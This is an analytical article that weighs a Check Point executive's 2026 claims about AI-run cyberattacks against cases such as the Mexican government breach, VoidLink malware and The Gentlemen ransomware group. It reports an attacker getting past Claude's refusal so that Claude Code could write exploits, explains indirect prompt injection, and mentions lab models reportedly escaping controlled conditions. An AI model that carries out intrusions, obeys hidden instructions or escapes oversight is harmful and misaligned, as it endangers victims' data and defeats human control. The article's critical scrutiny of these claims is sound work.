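In the first statement, made on 27 January in a press release for Check Point's yearly security report, Finkelstein said AI was changing "the mechanics of cyber attacks, not just their volume". The report itself was more conventional. In it, Check Point Research described AI as a "force multiplier" that sped up techniques attackers already used.

In his signed introduction to the AI Security Report of 14 July, Finkelstein wrote that AI "has crossed into the live attack chain". He cited intrusions that AI ran "with minimal human direction", malware that one developer produced in under a week, and criminal groups that used AI as "the primary operator" against government agencies. He wrote that AI had been seen as a "force multiplier" a year earlier, but his team had used that phrase as a heading less than six months before the report. The malware, VoidLink, was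 already public by January, so the main new evidence was the Mexican breach.

Finkelstein made a stronger claim in the press release for the July report, Check Point's *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026). He said operations that once needed a skilled team were being run by AI "as a sole operation", and that the expertise barrier "is disappearing". In the report's introduction, he had written only that the barrier was "compressing steadily".

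The third statement is the abstract of his talk at Check Point's Engage 2026 conference. It is about frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. According to Check Point's programme, the industry is "approaching" a shift to systems that can infer a product's weaknesses and navigate complex environments "with minimal context". This is mainly a forecast, whereas Finkelstein called the July report "a record of what already happened".

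### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican agencies and took tax, civil registry, vehicle and patient records, among others. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered material from servers the attacker had controlled. The material showed that the attacker typed 1,088 instructions and AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

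Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how the attacker divided the work between two AI tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mapped the networks, wrote exploits and gained higher levels of access. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, analysed data from the servers, and the attacker used its output to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got round its safeguards.

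This evidence is unusually good because it comes from a record of the attack itself. The totals match the "thousands of commands across dozens of sessions" in Finkelstein's introduction, but fit less well with "minimal human direction". Although AI saved a great deal of labour, a person directed the attack throughout, typing about one instruction for every five commands, or 32 instructions per session.

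AI didn't do everything else either, so "sole operation" goes too far for this case. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* puts Claude Code's share of the remote commands at about 75%. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) describes a mixture of manual techniques and AI-assisted automation.

Finkelstein's introduction could also suggest that his own team uncovered the breach. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* names Gambit as the finder, but the July press release credits only "industry reports". It is also not certain that one person was responsible. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to "a small group of individuals".

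Check Point Research puts the theft at roughly 400 million exposed records in total, and Live Science quotes a count that includes 195 million identities with tax records. Neither figure can be the number of living people affected, because Mexico has only about 130 million people.

### VoidLink

VoidLink is a set of tools for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, with more than 30 add-ons. Check Point's researchers first thought a team had built it over several months. Then they found that the developer had left a server directory containing source code, plans and test results open to anyone.

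Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reconstructs the project from those files. The earliest plan is timestamped 27 November 2025. A test report from 4 December records more than 88,000 lines of code, and by then someone had submitted a working version to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The plans described up to 30 weeks of work by three teams, but the researchers had watched the malware grow faster than that. Files from TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI programming tool, preserved some of the developer's original instructions to the AI.

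To try to repeat the process, the researchers gave the plans to an AI model in a standard version of TRAE and had it build the software in stages. The resulting code resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This shows that an AI model could have built VoidLink from the plans, but not how many people were behind the original. The original's pace of 88,000 lines in seven days, or more than 12,000 a day, is further evidence of AI use.

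In their original analysis in January, the researchers wrote that a single individual had "likely" directed the work, but the July report states without qualification that one person wrote it. The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase to start from, although the AI apparently rewrote all of it. The two timestamps are seven days apart, so "about a week" would be safer than "under a week".

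Elastic, another security company, provides some outside support. Its analysis, *Illuminating VoidLink*, draws on a separate collection of VoidLink's source code and programs, and Elastic called Check Point's evidence of AI authorship "compelling".

VoidLink supports only part of Finkelstein's argument. It is strong evidence that AI can help one person build advanced malware quickly, but the researchers wrote that it was "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack". They also thought the developer was capable and experienced, so the case shows that AI can make a skilled person much faster, but not that it removes the need for skill. FunkSec, the ransomware group from the 2025 report, is a better example of AI helping someone inexperienced.

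### The Gentlemen

The Gentlemen is a ransomware group that supplies its software to other criminals, who keep 90% of each ransom. In May 2026 its administrator admitted that someone had leaked an internal database. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) examines part of the leak, including private chats.

In those chats, the administrator said he had built the group's management panel in three days with AI. He added that users still need to understand what they are doing and correct the code. Members recommended AI models to one another and used them to look up technical details. They also discussed using a model on their own machines to sort through stolen data, but the member who thought it possible admitted he had no idea how.

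By the mid-May analysis, the group had published about 332 victims in 2026 and 412 in all. These counts leave out victims who paid quickly enough to stay off the site, and they don't measure what AI contributed. Check Point's researchers described the group's methods as "human-operated", and its members usually got in through exposed firewalls and remote-access devices. VPNCentral's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group Uses Fortinet Exploits, AI Tools, and Custom C2* covers a separate Ransom-ISAC analysis of 3,366 messages. It attributes the group's fast growth to the generous split, shared tools and ransomware that runs on several kinds of system.

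Check Point's researchers had about 44 megabytes of leaked material, while a screenshot from the seller showed over 16 gigabytes, so there may be more to learn about the group's use of AI. But from what is known, The Gentlemen are ordinary criminals who use AI as a programming aid, much as other software developers do.

### How common are attacks run by AI?

Finkelstein acknowledged in his introduction that, in most of the cases, AI's role came to light through the attacker's own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, rather than through victims' defences. The March–April digest extends this to every operation it covers.

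The known cases are therefore a poor sample. They overrepresent careless attackers and those who use commercial models, whose providers can watch for abuse. A careful attacker running a model privately might never appear. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* similarly says that capable criminals leave few traces on open forums. The evidence so far doesn't show how many cases are hidden, so it can't be used to estimate the share of attacks that AI runs.

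The July report advises analysts to assume that AI helped make an attacker's tools unless they have reason to think otherwise. That may be a sensible precaution, but counting cases on that assumption would not show that attackers used AI.

Check Point's attack statistics don't strengthen the evidence that AI is carrying out attacks. The January report gave an average of 1,968 attacks per organisation per week in 2025, up 70% since 2023, which implies about 1,160 in that year. The figure combines all kinds of attack, whether or not AI was involved, and has the usual problems of counts from a company's own products. Most of the rise also came before the main cases of AI operating inside intrusions, which date from late 2025 onwards, so the timing doesn't fit Finkelstein's later argument. AI may have contributed earlier by helping criminals write phishing emails, but the total doesn't show by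 how much.

Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reports that weekly attacks per organisation continued to rise, reaching 2,270 in June 2026, about 15% above the 2025 average. Ransomware incidents were 33% higher than in June 2025, and the ransomware group The Gentlemen had overtaken its rival Qilin. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

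### Evidence from AI companies, governments and other investigators

Evidence for Finkelstein's claim also comes from outside Check Point. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it linked to China and called GTG-1002. Claude Code reportedly did 80–90% of the hands-on work against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic had better evidence than most outsiders because it could see how the attackers were using its model. But it published no technical traces that others could check, and according to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason. The Mexican breach matters partly because it shows a similar method and left a record that people outside the AI company could study.

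Bissa Scanner, a mass break-in operation that had run since September 2025, is weaker evidence of AI as an attacker because conventional software did the breaking in while AI helped manage the operation. Researchers found an exposed server and confirmed more than 900 compromises. The operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanning software and to pick out the most valuable access.

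Another case in the July report is closer to what Finkelstein describes. An autonomous AI agent went from an initial break-in to copying a database in less than an hour. The report covers this in only one sentence, which links to an account by the security company Sysdig.

In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency response team reported LAMEHUG, malware that used an AI model to generate code while running on a victim's machine. Check Point Research considers it closer to a proof of concept than a tool in wide use. The American cyber security agency CISA has since ordered federal civilian agencies to fix certain high-risk flaws within three days, and India's agency has advised a 12-hour limit for the most critical systems exposed to the internet. These deadlines suggest that officials take faster attacks seriously, but they do not show how often AI runs a whole intrusion.

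The evidence for the claims in Finkelstein's Engage talk is stronger on AI finding flaws than on AI moving through unfamiliar networks. In its first month on a project to secure important software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws that nobody had fixed. It produced a working exploit at the first attempt in roughly 83% of cases. In one set of Firefox tests, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but a researcher with an ordinary Claude subscription found a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a widely used messaging program, and credited Claude with about 80% of the work.

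Several of the best-known examples, including Firefox and the operating system OpenBSD, are open-source programs whose code anyone can read. A model attacking a company's private network would usually have much less information, which is the situation Finkelstein's phrase "minimal context" seems to describe. In his abstract, he promises a live demonstration and findings from Check Point's Frontier AI Models Readiness Program. He doesn't explain the program there, though its name suggests preparation for models of this kind. A demonstration can show that something is possible, but Check Point chooses the target and the conditions.

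Later events have made it easier to believe that AI can act alone. In an unsigned item on 17 September 2026, Check Point Research wrote that the period's defining development came "not from attackers but from the AI labs themselves", whose models had escaped from controlled conditions. That is a different danger from criminals using AI, and it isn't clear whether Finkelstein contributed to the item. His latest known dated comment on AI is his press statement for the July report.

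### Companies' own use of AI

The second half of Finkelstein's introduction covers risks that companies create for themselves. He wrote that high-risk prompts had doubled "over the past year" and that the average organisation ran ten AI applications a month, many without formal approval. Check Point Research counts a prompt, meaning a request sent to an AI system, as high-risk if it contains sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data and goes to an outside AI service.

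The share rose from 2% to 4% of prompts. The press release is wrong to call this a year-on-year doubling, because the measurements cover only the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026. Growth was also uneven, with the share already at 3.2% in January and February and at 3.6% in March and April.

The July report attributes the numbers to "Check Point data", and the spring digest says they come from corporate environments. They presumably cover customers whose AI use Check Point's products can observe, and those customers may not be typical of companies in general. The mix of customers could affect the numbers a lot, because 5.91% of prompts in business services were high-risk between January and May, compared with 0.65% in information technology.

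The share of risky prompts also depends on the definition of risk. In March and April, 18% of prompts contained potentially sensitive information, five times the high-risk share. A high-risk prompt sends sensitive data to an outside service, but this doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the service might protect the data properly.

Check Point reports that 87–93% of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt each month. The volume of prompts makes this less surprising. The average user sent 70 prompts in May. If 4% of prompts were high-risk, a company with 100 users would expect about 280 of them that month, so almost any sizeable company would have at least one.

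AI systems can also be targets. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI system will follow them. Check Point's detections of long malicious inputs, which often take this form, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts. An outside study cited in the July report found roughly 15,300 hidden instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 78,000. Ordinary marketers and website owners had planted some of them, often to get a more favourable description of a product.

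### Check Point's commercial interest

Check Point sells products for nearly every problem in the July report. Its press release lists these products after the findings, including software that detects employees' unapproved use of AI and stops sensitive data from reaching chatbots. Finkelstein's statement ends by urging organisations to govern AI use, secure their AI systems and defend "at machine speed", recommendations that closely match the three groups of products listed after it.

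Check Point has reasons to promote AI security. Globes reported on 30 July 2026, about two weeks after the AI report came out, that the company had narrowly missed revenue forecasts and that product sales were weak. The article also covered the launch of a firewall for AI. In November, People and Computers, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Check Point had appointed Rafi Krechmer as head of marketing, with an emphasis on AI security.

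This is a good reason to be wary of Finkelstein's broadest statements and of statistics that only Check Point can inspect. It matters less for the Mexican breach, where the key evidence came from Gambit, and for VoidLink, where Elastic had its own copy of the code. Check Point's researchers also published details that weaken the sales message, including that The Gentlemen had not got beyond talking about a private AI model.
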